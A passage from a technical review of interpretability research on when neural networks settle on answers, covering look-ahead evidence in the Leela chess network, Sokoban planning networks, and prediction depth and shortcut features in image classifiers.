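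The test positions may also affect when an answer forms, since opening moves can come from memory. Monroe and colleagues leave out the first ten moves of each game for this reason when they evaluate Maia-3, whereas Davis and Sukthankar's test positions all come from those moves. LCB's answers might form in much later layers when the position is an unfamiliar middlegame. Neither study compares when answers settle in openings with when they settle later in the game.

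Splitting each move into two tokens could also make LCB's answers appear to form earlier. At the start of a game, White has 20 legal moves, two for each of ten pieces. A random choice among these moves is right 5% of the time. A random choice of piece is right 10% of the time, and given the piece, a random choice between its two destinations is right half the time. Davis and Sukthankar average over both kinds of token. Separate results for starting squares and destinations would show how much the easier destination tokens contribute to that average.

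The networks' design is another possible cause. In the first version of their study, Sandmann and colleagues also measured rank correlation in several sizes of GPT-2 and found that it rises almost linearly across layers. LCB has the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, so its steady approach to the output may have little to do with chess. Leela normalizes its residual stream after each addition, and Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this design from that of the game. They also note that a few dozen legal moves are far fewer options than a language model's vocabulary.

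### Imitating stronger players

The remaining difference is what the networks learned to predict. A move people often play may take less computation to predict than the move a long search would choose. Maia-3's rating input allows a partial test of this. Litman kept the weights of an eight-layer Maia-3 fixed and raised the rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100.

At each rating, Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn and recorded how much the logit of a chosen move changed, ignoring the direction of the change. The average layer of the heads, weighted by these changes, is the causal centre of mass:

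centre of mass = sum of (layer × size of change) / sum of sizes of change

If removing a head in layer 2 changed the logit by 1, removing a head in layer 6 changed it by 3, and no other head had any effect, the centre of mass would be 5.

For forks of king and queen, the centre moved deeper at all 18 steps. The total shift was 0.88 layers for knight forks and between 0.52 and 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. These figures cover only positions where the fork was the top move at every rating. In Litman's logit-lens readings, the forks also took longer to reach 75% of their final logit as the rating rose.

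Greater confidence in strong moves does not seem to be enough alone to explain why later heads matter more in Maia-3 at higher ratings. The probability of the best alternative to the fork fell from about 14% to between 6 and 9%, yet that move's centre still moved 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper. The centres for blunders also moved deeper.

The opposite result would also have been plausible. Tom Griffiths, a Princeton professor, suggested to Litman that a more skilled network should detect features such as forks earlier, because more layers could then use them.

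Litman's result fits the idea that predicting stronger play needs later layers, but the shift is less than one layer out of eight. Maia-3 predicts human moves at every rating, so the experiment doesn't show what training on search results would do. Monroe and colleagues used their architecture to train some networks on human moves and others on the results of Leela's searches. Applying the same lens to both kinds of network on the same positions would be a better test, because it would come closer to isolating the effect of the training target. Readings from the 23-million and 79-million-parameter versions of Maia-3 would also be useful, but none appear to have been published.

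Litman's puzzle results bear on whether late computation means longer calculation. For each type of puzzle, Litman measured how much further the solution's centre moved as the rating rose than the centre of the best other move in the same position. The difference was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three, with overlapping margins of error. For sacrifices, it was indistinguishable from zero. If higher ratings made the network calculate further and this required later layers, the checkmates in three should have shifted most. But these figures measure only how depth changes with rating, so longer checkmates could still rely on later layers than shorter ones at any given rating.

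### Othello-GPT and general language models

Some game-playing networks have no single answer to settle on. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on random legal games of Othello. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) points out that such games include many poor moves, so the training involves no long-term strategy. The network learns to give every legal move the same probability. With ten legal moves, each gets about 10%, and tiny differences decide which one ranks first. The layer where the top move settles would therefore be close to meaningless.

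A more useful measure would be precision at *k*, with *k* set to the number of legal moves, because it would show when the network has worked out which moves are legal. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict the legal moves. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) takes its readings after layer 5 because accuracy is high there, which fits this order. But these are intermediate results, and their order doesn't show the network forming a preference for one legal move over another.

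Chess puzzles have a best move, but general-purpose language models often miss it. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Llama-3.1-70B ranks the correct move first in 28.5% of 200 endgame puzzles and in the top three in 57.5%, even though it chooses from a filtered list of candidates. For most of these puzzles, tracking the correct move through the model's layers would therefore mean following an answer that the model doesn't give.

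### Captures, checks and sacrifices

In Leela's readings, some kinds of move also seem to tend to take the lead before others. Sandmann and colleagues describe a progression in puzzle 62FeU from captures to checks, then to a positional rook move, then to a sacrifice. They also publish the probabilities for five other solved puzzles, which show how far the progression holds. In the table, the numbers in brackets are layers.

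| Solution | Leading moves |
|---|---|
| 62FeU: knight sacrifice on g3 | Captures (0–5), the sacrifice (6–8), a queen check (9–10), the sacrifice (11), a rook move (12), the sacrifice (13–14) |
| Knight sacrifice on g6 | A queen check (0), a knight move (1), the queen check (2), a queen move (3), a rook move (4–8), the sacrifice (9–14) |
| Queen sacrifice on e8 | Captures (0–12), the sacrifice (13–14) |
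| Bishop sacrifice on h2 | A pawn move (0), a capture (1–6), a rook move and the capture in turn (7–11), the sacrifice (12–14) |
| 9JvtA: knight check on d6 | A pawn move (0), captures (1–13), the knight check (14) |
| 70v1B: queen takes on e8 | Captures (0–14) |

The six puzzles fit the beginning and end of the progression fairly well. A capture leads at layer 1 in five of them. The exception is the g6 sacrifice, where the only capture never gets more than about 8% from layer 0 on. The four sacrifices first lead at layers 6, 9, 12 and 13.

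The middle of the progression has much less support. A check that is neither the solution nor a capture leads in only two puzzles, and in one of them it leads at layer 0. Even in 62FeU, the sacrifice leads before the queen check and the rook move do. The categories also overlap. All four sacrifices give check, and so do some of the captures that lead in the puzzle with the queen sacrifice. In the puzzle with the g6 sacrifice, a rook move leads for five layers before the sacrifice does. That rook move attacks the black queen, so it is a threat rather than a positional move.

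The four puzzles also can't establish that sacrifices in particular come late, because the sacrifice is the correct move in all of them. Leela might find correct moves late whether or not they are sacrifices. Positions in which a similar sacrifice fails would separate these explanations. If unsound sacrifices also gained probability in the late layers, the kind of move would matter. If only sound ones did, the late layers would more likely be distinguishing good moves from bad.

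Sandmann and colleagues have another measure that doesn't rely on individual cases. For each legal move, they compute how much it changes a term in the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, such as the safety of the king. They then weight the changes by the layer's move probabilities:

preference for a term = sum of *p*(move) × change in the term

If a layer gave 75% to a move that improved king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn and 25% to a move that reduced it by 40, its preference for king safety would be +5.

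On this measure, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers give more weight to protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This supports the idea that Leela's first candidates are aggressive, but the late shift is towards safety on average, so the late sacrifices may be typical of puzzles that Leela solves rather than of its choices in general. The same shift may be part of the reason why a winning sacrifice loses first place in some forgotten puzzles, since Leela solved more puzzles when Sandmann and colleagues made the opponent's threats count for less at layer 13.

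## Testing whether an answer was calculated

Leela's last three layers add most of its playing strength, and in four of the published puzzles a sacrifice becomes the top choice only at layer 6 or later. These timings don't show whether the network looked ahead. The number of layers rules out some possibilities, but fewer than it first seems to. Learning more requires changing the board or the network's internal vectors and measuring the effect on the answer.

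### What the number of layers rules out

A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so when each result depends on the one before, the network has to compute them in order. A move that leads at layer 2 has been through only three rounds of attention, so its lead cannot rest on a chain of ten such results. To that extent, we can infer how the network chose a move from how early the move took the lead.

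But the number of moves in a line is a poor guide to the number of dependent steps. To see that the knight sacrifice on g6 works, a network needs to detect that a pawn can take the knight, that moving this pawn opens the h-file, that White's queen covers the king's escape square, and that the rook can reach h4. None of these facts depends on the others, so one layer could in principle establish them all, and one or two more could combine them.

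Leela's design suits this kind of parallel work. Each layer has 24 attention heads, each with a weight for every pair of squares, which makes 98,304 weights per layer. The input already marks which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move. A component called smolgen also uses the vectors of all 64 squares to adjust the attention weights, so a single layer can do more than one simple operation.

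Some long chains also need fewer rounds than they have links. Suppose every square on a path stores the next square. In one round, each square can copy what the next square stores, which is the square two steps ahead. A second round extends this to four steps and a third to eight. This works only if every step is fixed in advance, which is rarely true in chess because a player's options depend on the opponent's reply, although forced sequences come closer.

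A move may also take an early lead without any calculation and keep it after later layers calculate. In puzzle 70v1B, a preference for captures and checks is enough to put the winning queen capture first at layer 0. If a later layer then worked out that the capture wins, it would stay first and the readings might hardly change. Early settling therefore narrows down how the move came to lead, but doesn't show what the network did with it afterwards. More layers can contribute to a late answer, but the network may have used them for something other than look-ahead.

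### Changing a fact that refutes the move

The simplest causal test changes the board so that the move no longer works and leaves the network as it is. Jenner and colleagues automatically built such boards for about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weak network fails. In the g6 example, the change is on h6, between h4 and the black king, where a piece blocks the rook's check. Leela's probability for the sacrifice falls below 10% on the altered board. This drop was a condition for choosing the board, so it isn't a finding.

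It also does not show whether Leela represented the rook on h4 with its path blocked or had learned to treat the obstacle on h6 as another exception to a pattern. Telling these apart requires following the information through the layers.

### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching does this in four steps:

1. Run Leela on the altered board and store its vectors.
2. Run it on the original board, but replace one square's vector after one layer with the stored vector.
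3. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Record how far the log-odds of the winning move have fallen.

With 64 squares and 15 layers, there are 960 places to patch in each puzzle. A large fall after a patch means the later layers used something on that square that differs between the two boards. The test can't detect information that is the same on both boards, however much the network relies on it.

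Jenner and colleagues found that the important square changes with depth. In the early layers it is the altered square (h6 in the example), as expected, because the boards differ only there at the input. In the last layers it is g6, where the knight lands, because the policy head uses that square's vector to score the move. In the middle layers, h4 becomes important, although the rook would arrive there only two turns later.

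Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's landing square after layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares that were neither altered nor the landing square of the first or third move. These averaged 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%. The difference is convincing because choosing the largest of 61 effects favours the comparison squares.

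Patching the squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles with obvious replies, and they suggest that such replies may need little processing. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network wouldn't make the first move look worse. Patching may therefore miss parts of a calculation whose loss doesn't make the move under test look worse.

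### The link from the third move to the first

The policy head doesn't use h4 when it scores the knight's move to g6, so some component has to carry the information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 attention heads separately. One of them, a layer 12 head they call L12H12, stood out.

Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of receiving and sending squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 is the one that moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. If the largest weight fell on a random pair, this would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles.

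Jenner and colleagues then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log-odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The whole network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so this is unusually precise evidence of a route by which a future move influences the choice of the present one.

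In most puzzles, though, the fall was smaller than 1.5. Even a fall of 1.5 wouldn't necessarily change the choice, since a move with a 95% probability would still have 81%. Either Leela has other routes for the same information, or many of its answers don't rely heavily on it.

L12H12 is the best-documented piece of look-ahead in Leela, but because it is in layer 12, it cannot explain why a move already led at layer 11 or earlier. In Sandmann and colleagues' published readings for a knight sacrifice on g6, the sacrifice already leads at layer 9. Something else must have put it first, though L12H12 may have helped to keep it in the lead.

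Information also has to travel in the other direction, from a future move to its consequences. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. They reasoned that if the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads might compute what a rook would do there.

To test this, the researchers blocked information flowing out of the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would land there. They left open the connection to the piece's starting square so that the network could still consider the move. They used puzzles with more than three moves, in which the third move has consequences still to be worked out. In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

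This control matters because the rook isn't on h4 yet. If the network had stored only general facts about h4, such as which pieces attack it, we would be less likely to see the rook's lines matter so much more than the bishop's. The result fits a network that works out what a rook could do from h4 before the rook gets there. It doesn't show that the heads exist for this purpose, and they probably also serve simpler purposes.

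### Reading the third move with a probe

Patching shows that the third move's landing square matters but not what its vector contains. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to find the third move. They modelled it on L12H12, which compares two squares to decide how much information to pass between them. Write *t* for the landing square of the first move. The probe scores each square *y* as

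score(*y*) = (*U* *h*<sub>y</sub>) · (*V* *h*<sub>t</sub>) + *c*

where *h*<sub>y</sub> and *h*<sub>t</sub> are the vectors of the two squares after a given layer. Training sets the constant *c* and the matrices *U* and *V*, which reduce each vector from 768 entries to 32. A softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form starts from the third move's landing square and predicts where the piece comes from.

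Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the landing square mostly rose through the layers and peaked at 92% after layer 12. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the same kind of probe reached 15%.

A random guess among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time, so the probe learned something even from the untrained network. Random weights still preserve information about where the pieces stand, which gives some clue to the third move. The gap between 15% and 92% shows that training gave Leela's vectors information that the probe couldn't easily extract from the board.

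A trained network presumably also stores general facts, such as which squares are under attack, and the probe might still be combining them into a third move that Leela itself never represents. A stricter control would be to train the same kind of probe on the weak network that fails these puzzles. If that probe could read the third move nearly as well, the 92% would be little evidence of look-ahead.

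The figure also applies only to the selected puzzles, which have a definite third move to predict.

The probe and the interventions support each other, because the probe shows what the network contains and the interventions show that the output depends on the same square. However, the output might depend on different information stored there. Removing from the vectors only the directions the probe uses, and then checking whether the first move loses probability, would help test this.

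### Longer lines and alternative lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz applied the same methods to lines of five and seven moves. The count includes both players' moves, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth.

The fifth move's landing square often matters, but how much it matters depends on where the earlier moves land. The table uses Cruz's labels, in which a repeated digit means a repeated landing square.

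| Last three landing squares | Three-move puzzles | Five-move puzzles | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two the same | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| All different | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| Last two the same | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

In the top row, the opponent usually captures a piece the solver has just moved, and the solver then plays elsewhere. In the bottom row, the solver's last move captures the piece the opponent has just moved. Leela may need little look-ahead to find this recapture, but Cruz doesn't test this explanation.

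L12H12 follows a similar pattern. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's landing square to those of the third and first moves. Cruz concludes that the head responds to the relation between the squares rather than to a fixed point in the line. The rule has exceptions, such as 12334 puzzles, where the head mainly connects the third move to the first, although the rule implies a link from the fifth.

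The evidence is much weaker for the seventh move than for the third and fifth. Patching the seventh move's landing square usually has a small effect, and the probe does only slightly better than on an untrained network. The paper's claim that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead is still defensible.

Even for the third move, Leela seems to use different mechanisms in different puzzles. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in longer lines without checkmate. In the 122 and 123 sets, no single head has a strong effect. Jenner and colleagues found a related difference in puzzles whose first two moves land on different squares, where removing the one link from the third move to the first did less damage than removing the rest of L12H12's links.

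To test whether Leela goes beyond following one line and compares several, Cruz used puzzles in which it gives substantial probability to two first moves, A and B. Patching the landing square of B's third move often raised the probability of A's first move, and vice versa. Leela must therefore hold information about both lines in the same run.

It is less clear that the network weighs one line against the other. Probabilities have to sum to one, so anything that lowers B's probability raises A's. If the two moves have equal logits and the other moves have negligible probability, each gets 50%. Lowering B's logit by 1 then raises A to 73%, even if the network scored the two moves separately. L12H12 also appeared to handle each line separately. The groups were small too, with 36 to 111 puzzles each.

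### Calculation or a learned pattern

A network that had learned the g6 sacrifice as a pattern with enough exceptions could give similar patching and probing results. Cruz concedes that the results can't settle whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

The results do rule out the simplest version of the pattern account, in which Leela stores separate solutions for particular arrangements of pieces. L12H12 links different pairs of squares in different puzzles, for later moves as well as the third. The probe uses one set of matrices for the whole board and works on puzzles it wasn't trained on. The rook heads matter when a rook will land on the square, and the bishop heads when a bishop will. Thousands of separately stored solutions would be unlikely to share so many mechanisms.

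However, a more flexible pattern matcher could share it, because general circuits for questions such as "could a rook on this square reach the king?" would help with recognizing patterns too. The new puzzles also came from the same collection as the training puzzles, so the probe's success on them doesn't show how Leela would handle an unfamiliar kind of tactic.

The dependence on the type of position is some evidence that the network doesn't use a fully general procedure. A program that only played moves forward and evaluated the result should treat a line the same way whether or not two of its moves land on the same square. A difference would fit a network that had learned a few broad families of tactics, but it would also fit one that can look ahead and has learned faster methods for common cases, as strong human players have.

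Unfamiliar positions would be more informative. Cruz constructed positions in which two different first moves each force checkmate, and Leela sometimes chose neither. In one such position, L12H12 still gave the most weight to the squares of the two mating lines, but the weights were small. When Cruz changed the position to discourage the competing rook moves, the weights became much larger. Cruz suggests that such positions may never have appeared in Leela's training, because the Lichess collection contains none. But Lichess puzzles have only one winning move by design, so the collection would lack these positions however often they arise in games.

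Very long forced lines offer another possible test. The longer a line is, the less likely it is that training included anything like it, so success on extremely long lines would be hard to explain by pattern recognition. Leela's fading response to the seventh move is consistent with both pattern recognition and calculation, because even a network that calculates can perform only a limited number of steps in 15 layers.

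On balance, Leela's answers in many of these puzzles are calculated in the sense that they depend causally on information about a future move. The evidence for a general ability to follow new lines is much weaker. Jenner and colleagues say they can't describe the algorithm precisely, and they don't claim that Leela compares different lines.

All the main patching tests damage a correct answer, which many kinds of interference could do. A more demanding test would make the network choose a specific wrong answer. In the g6 example, a researcher could run Leela on the board with h6 blocked and insert the vector for h4 from the board where the mate works. If Leela then played the losing sacrifice, and vectors from unrelated squares didn't have this effect, the h4 vector would be enough to cause that choice.

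### Planning in Sokoban networks

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network learned the game by trial and error, without an explicit model of what its actions do. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each action.

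Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The probes did far better on the network's vectors than on the raw board. Together, their predictions form connected routes that usually link boxes to targets.

To test whether these routes control the network's behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, with random vectors of similar size as the control.

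| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe vectors | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Player's route, random vectors | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The random vectors gave very uneven results, so the exact size of each gap is uncertain. But after the intervention, the network carried out a different plan that the researchers had chosen, rather than just playing worse. Most of the Leela experiments have no comparable result. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less systematic, and comes largely from examples in which a route first leads through an obstacle and then changes to a longer one that works.

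Researchers can also test directly whether time matters in the Sokoban network. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five turns at the start of a level, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, the routes read by the probes became more accurate. During training, the network became able to solve more levels with this extra time as the internal routes emerged. Leela always makes one pass through 15 layers, so researchers can't give it more time in the same way.

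*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps by which a recurrent Sokoban network forms a plan. Certain channels store the planned moves, and the weights between them encode how each action changes a position. The network uses these weights to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route form. The evidence for calculation therefore includes the steps of the process, as well as the finding that future moves are present and important.

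Sokoban is an easier setting for this kind of algorithm because there is no opponent and a route is a path on the board. The recurrent networks also reuse the same weights on every pass, so they can learn one planning step and repeat it. Each of Leela's layers has its own weights, so the network has to learn a step separately at every depth where it needs it. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, so recurrence helps but may not be necessary.

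These networks can form a long plan in fewer steps than its length suggests. If a network builds a ten-square route from both ends, adding one square at each end per step, the two halves meet after five steps. The networks also extend several routes at once.

### Testing early and late answers separately

None of these experiments directly compares answers that settle early with answers that settle late. Cruz groups puzzles by landing square and by whether they end in checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues come closer by studying puzzles that Leela fails. Among those where patching shows look-ahead and the correct move still ranks first at layer 13, cutting the L12H12 link removes that move from first place in 29.9% of cases. But this result covers only one layer and has no group of early-settling answers for comparison.

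A direct test would start with matched pairs of boards. In each pair, the best move works on one board, but a distant change on the other refutes it. The set would include pairs on which Leela still plays the refuted move.

The researcher would then use the logit lens to find the settling layer on each original board, and sort the pairs by that layer into groups such as 0 to 4, 5 to 9 and 10 to 14. The groups should have similar shares of captures, checks and checkmates, numbers of legal moves, patterns of landing squares and final move probabilities. Otherwise an apparent effect of timing might just reflect easier puzzles in the early group.

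When an answer settles early, the effect of each change needs to be measured twice. If the move settles at layer 3, comparing the layer 3 readings on the two boards shows whether the refuting fact had affected the answer by then, and comparing the final outputs shows whether it had an effect later.

| Refutation changes the layer 3 reading | Refutation changes the final output | Likely explanation |
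|---|---|---|
| No | No | A heuristic that later layers don't correct |
| No | Yes | An early candidate that later layers check |
| Yes | Yes | A short calculation, or a pattern that includes the refuting fact |

Patching the third move's landing square would then help distinguish between the two explanations in the last row. If the early reading depends on that square, especially on the lines of the piece that will land there, a short calculation becomes more likely. For the middle row, the researcher would patch the square in later layers and cut the L12H12 link. Neither change can alter the reading at layer 3, so any effect on the output must come from what the network does after the answer has settled.

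The same interventions should have large effects in the late group if late answers usually come from look-ahead. If many late answers barely changed, their timing would need another explanation, such as a close choice between two good moves.

The puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected could supply part of the data. Because a weak network fails these puzzles, the answer may settle early on only a few of them. But if it settled by layer 4 on even 5% of the 22,500, the early group would have more than 1,100 puzzles. Clear cases of uncorrected heuristics would have to come from elsewhere, ideally from ordinary games, because the procedure that produced the altered boards removed such cases.

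## Early answers and shortcuts in image and language models

Chess researchers have not compared early and late answers as groups, but studies of image classifiers have made a similar comparison. A researcher can add a misleading clue to the training images and check whether the network's answers then settle at an earlier layer. No experiment on language models is quite as direct, though readings from their layers show which words rank highest in the early layers, what replaces them later, and whether harder problems take more layers.

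### Prediction depth

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "bird" or "airplane". Many older classifiers are convolutional networks, and the vectors in their middle layers often have a different size from those the output step expects, so the logit lens doesn't fit them directly. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, read the layers by comparing images with one another:

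1. Run the training images through the network and store their vectors after each chosen layer.
2. For the image under test, find the 30 training images with the most similar vectors at that layer.
3. Take the most common class among those 30 as the layer's answer.
4. Repeat this for every chosen layer, including the raw input and the final probabilities.

Prediction depth is the earliest layer from which a vote among neighbours matches the network's final class at every layer. It is the settling layer, measured with this vote instead of the output head. The vote needs no training, but it uses the labels of the training images, so, like a probe, it can pick up information about the class that later layers ignore.

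Baldock and colleagues trained 250 copies of ResNet18, a common convolutional network, each on a random 90% of the images, and measured prediction depth on the images each copy had not seen. Images whose answers settle early are usually typical members of their class. The network classifies them correctly more often and learns to do so earlier in training, and copies trained on different subsets agree on them more. Average depth is lowest for pictures of clothing, followed by house numbers, ten kinds of object, and a hundred kinds of object. A person would rank the difficulty of these tasks in roughly the same order. Leela shows a similar pattern with easy and hard puzzles.

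An early answer can still be wrong. Baldock and colleagues describe a group of images that "look like a different class". For example, the network mistakes birds in flight against a blue background for airplanes. The network settles on an answer early for these images, and that answer nearly always differs from the label. Copies of the network trained on different subsets of the data tend to make the same mistake. A rule such as "a winged shape on blue is an airplane" would produce this pattern, but nobody tested this by changing the backgrounds. The group also includes mislabelled images, for which the early answer may be right.

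Prediction depth also depends on how a network is trained. Baldock and colleagues trained one network with a loss that stops rewarding confidence once the correct class has the highest score. The average gap between its top two logits was about 0.0002, compared with 16 after ordinary training. Its vectors grouped the training images by class only in the last layers. The researchers also changed the optimizer, so they can't say which change caused the delay. Both networks were trained on the same images and labels, so harder problems can't explain why one settled so late.

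### Shortcuts planted in images

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, use prediction depth to detect such features. They argue that a spurious feature does harm only if the network finds it easier to learn than the feature it should be using:

difficulty of the task with the spurious feature < difficulty without the link between that feature and the label

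Average prediction depth can serve as the measure of difficulty.

In their main test, each image consists of two pictures, one above the other. During training, the top picture predicts the label just as well as the bottom one. The researchers then blank out the top picture. Accuracy stays the same if the network relies on the bottom picture, but falls to about 50%, chance level for two classes, if it relies on the top one. The numbers in brackets give the average prediction depth for each kind of picture on its own.

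| Bottom picture | Top picture | Accuracy with the top blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Photographs of vehicles (6.8) | 99% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 51% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Photographs of vehicles (6.8) | 98% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 50% |
| Digits (2.2) | Photographs of vehicles (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | 69% |

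With the top picture present, all six networks reach at least 98.9% accuracy, so ordinary accuracy doesn't show which ones depend on that picture. Without it, the networks that had a harder picture on top still do well, but the two that had digits on top do no better than chance. In the last row, the two depths are close, and the result varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. Murali and colleagues suggest that two similarly easy features are equivalent to the network, so its random starting weights influence which one it learns.

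The digits are a shortcut when they are the top picture and what the network is supposed to use when they are the bottom picture. As a shortcut, they leave the network unable to do the task without them. An answer based on the digits could settle around layer 2 in both cases, so timing alone can't show whether the answer relies on a shortcut. That depends on how the researchers assigned the labels, which no measurement inside the network can reveal.

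To isolate the effect of a shortcut, Murali and colleagues trained two copies of a network to classify ten Japanese characters, one on plain images and the other on the same images with a white patch whose position depended on the character. The patch lowered the average prediction depth from 5.25 to 1.06. The copy trained with patches classified about 8% of plain images correctly, compared with 98% for the other copy and 10% for random guessing. Since the training sets differed only in the patch, this is strong evidence that a shortcut can cause a network to settle on an answer early.

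The effect also appears in photographs. In one training set, 90% of the cows stood on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. The network's answers peaked at layer 1, and its accuracy was 59.9% on test images with cows on water and birds on grass. With balanced backgrounds in training, the answers settled later and accuracy on the reversed backgrounds rose to 80.2%.

Results on medical images are less clear. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on X-rays. In a network trained to detect collapsed lungs, answers settled at an average depth of 53 when all the patients with the condition had a drain, and 75 when none did. The network gave a patient with a collapsed lung a higher score than a healthy one 94% of the time if the patient had a drain, and 74% of the time if not. The two groups contain different patients, so the drain may not explain the whole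 difference. Still, many answers had settled at layers 4 and 40 after one pass through the training data, and visualizations showed that the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant marks.

Murali and colleagues recommend treating an early peak as a reason to suspect a heuristic, especially when people find the task hard. This is more cautious than inferring a heuristic from timing alone. The same advice applies to chess, where an answer at layer 0 is unremarkable if the move simply recaptures a piece, but suspicious if the move's benefit appears only several turns later.

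They also explain why training favours shortcuts, using a measure of how much a model of limited size can learn from an image:

usable information = log<sub>2</sub> *p*(label, given the image) − log<sub>2</sub> *p*(label, given no image)

For the Japanese characters, the average of the first term is −0.0585 without the patch and −0.0024 with it, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 96.0% and 99.8% for the correct label. The network can therefore predict the label more confidently by using the patch. Murali and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that a large enough gap in prediction depth between two datasets implies a gap in usable information.

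Depth may not be essential to the method. The researchers repeated part of the analysis with a group of linear models, which have no intermediate layers, and measured how uncertain their predictions were. Ranking the datasets by this uncertainty gave the same order of difficulty, and the patch again made the characters look far too easy. Early settling is thus one of the signs of a simple feature in these experiments.

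The experiments can show that simple features tend to give early answers, but not that late answers come from calculation, because these networks have no future moves to represent. By the definition used for chess, recognizing a cow from its shape is as much a heuristic as recognizing it from the grass around it.

### Late answers without calculation

Some image classifiers replace an early answer based on the image with one they have memorized. Baldock and colleagues replaced 40% of the labels in a training set with random ones and trained a network until it had learned them. In the early layers, the mislabelled images still resembled other images of their true class. They moved towards the random label only in later layers. Nothing in the picture predicts a random label, so the network must have memorized it.

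The same pattern could appear in a chess network. The network might learn a general preference for a certain sacrifice in its early layers and store individual exceptions in later ones. Layer-by-layer readings would then show the chosen move changing late, which would look like calculation even though the network had only matched the position to a similar one it had stored.

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, studied late changes of this kind by attaching six small classifiers to an existing network, at the points where it had done about 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90% of its computation. They trained only the small classifiers, so the original network's predictions stayed the same.

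A network overthinks when it could have given the correct answer before its last layer. Usually this only wastes computation. At least one of the small classifiers at earlier layers was correct for 95% of the images in a ten-class task, and for 69% in a harder task with 200 classes. Sometimes, however, the later layers replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On the 200-class task, the network VGG-16 classified 59% of images correctly at its output. For another 16%, the output was wrong but at least one of the small classifiers had been correct. These images made up about 39% of the network's errors, and the share reached about half in other cases.

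Six extra classifiers also provide six extra chances to be right by luck. If each guessed independently among ten classes, at least one would be right 47% of the time. With 200 classes, that falls to 3%, so the VGG-16 result is much more convincing than a similar share on a ten-class task. The extra classifiers were also trained on correct labels, so they may have computed some answers themselves rather than reading them from the network. Leela's forgotten puzzles don't have this problem, because the readings come from the network's own output head.

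Kaya and colleagues suggest that the later layers pick up fine details that lead to wrong answers. In one example, the first small classifier identified a banana from its overall shape, but the final output was "ice cream", based on the exposed top of the fruit. Baldock and colleagues found a similar group of images and chose the 100 most extreme cases. The full network classified 25% of these correctly, while a vote among neighbours at layer 4 got 98% right. But identifying the group required knowing the labels and measuring each image both when it was in the training set and when it was left out, so this method can't show when a network's early layers are more reliable on a new image.

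In practice, a system must decide when to stop without knowing the right answer. Kaya and colleagues stopped theirs once one of the small classifiers was confident enough. This saved a lot of computation but missed many of the correct answers that later layers changed to wrong ones. The small classifiers gave those answers a probability of only about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct answers. Disagreement between layers was a better sign of error than low final confidence. Kaya and colleagues measured it by adding up the differences between the final probabilities and those from each earlier classifier. Only 5.5% of errors showed less disagreement than the average correct answer, while 24% had higher final confidence than the average correct answer.

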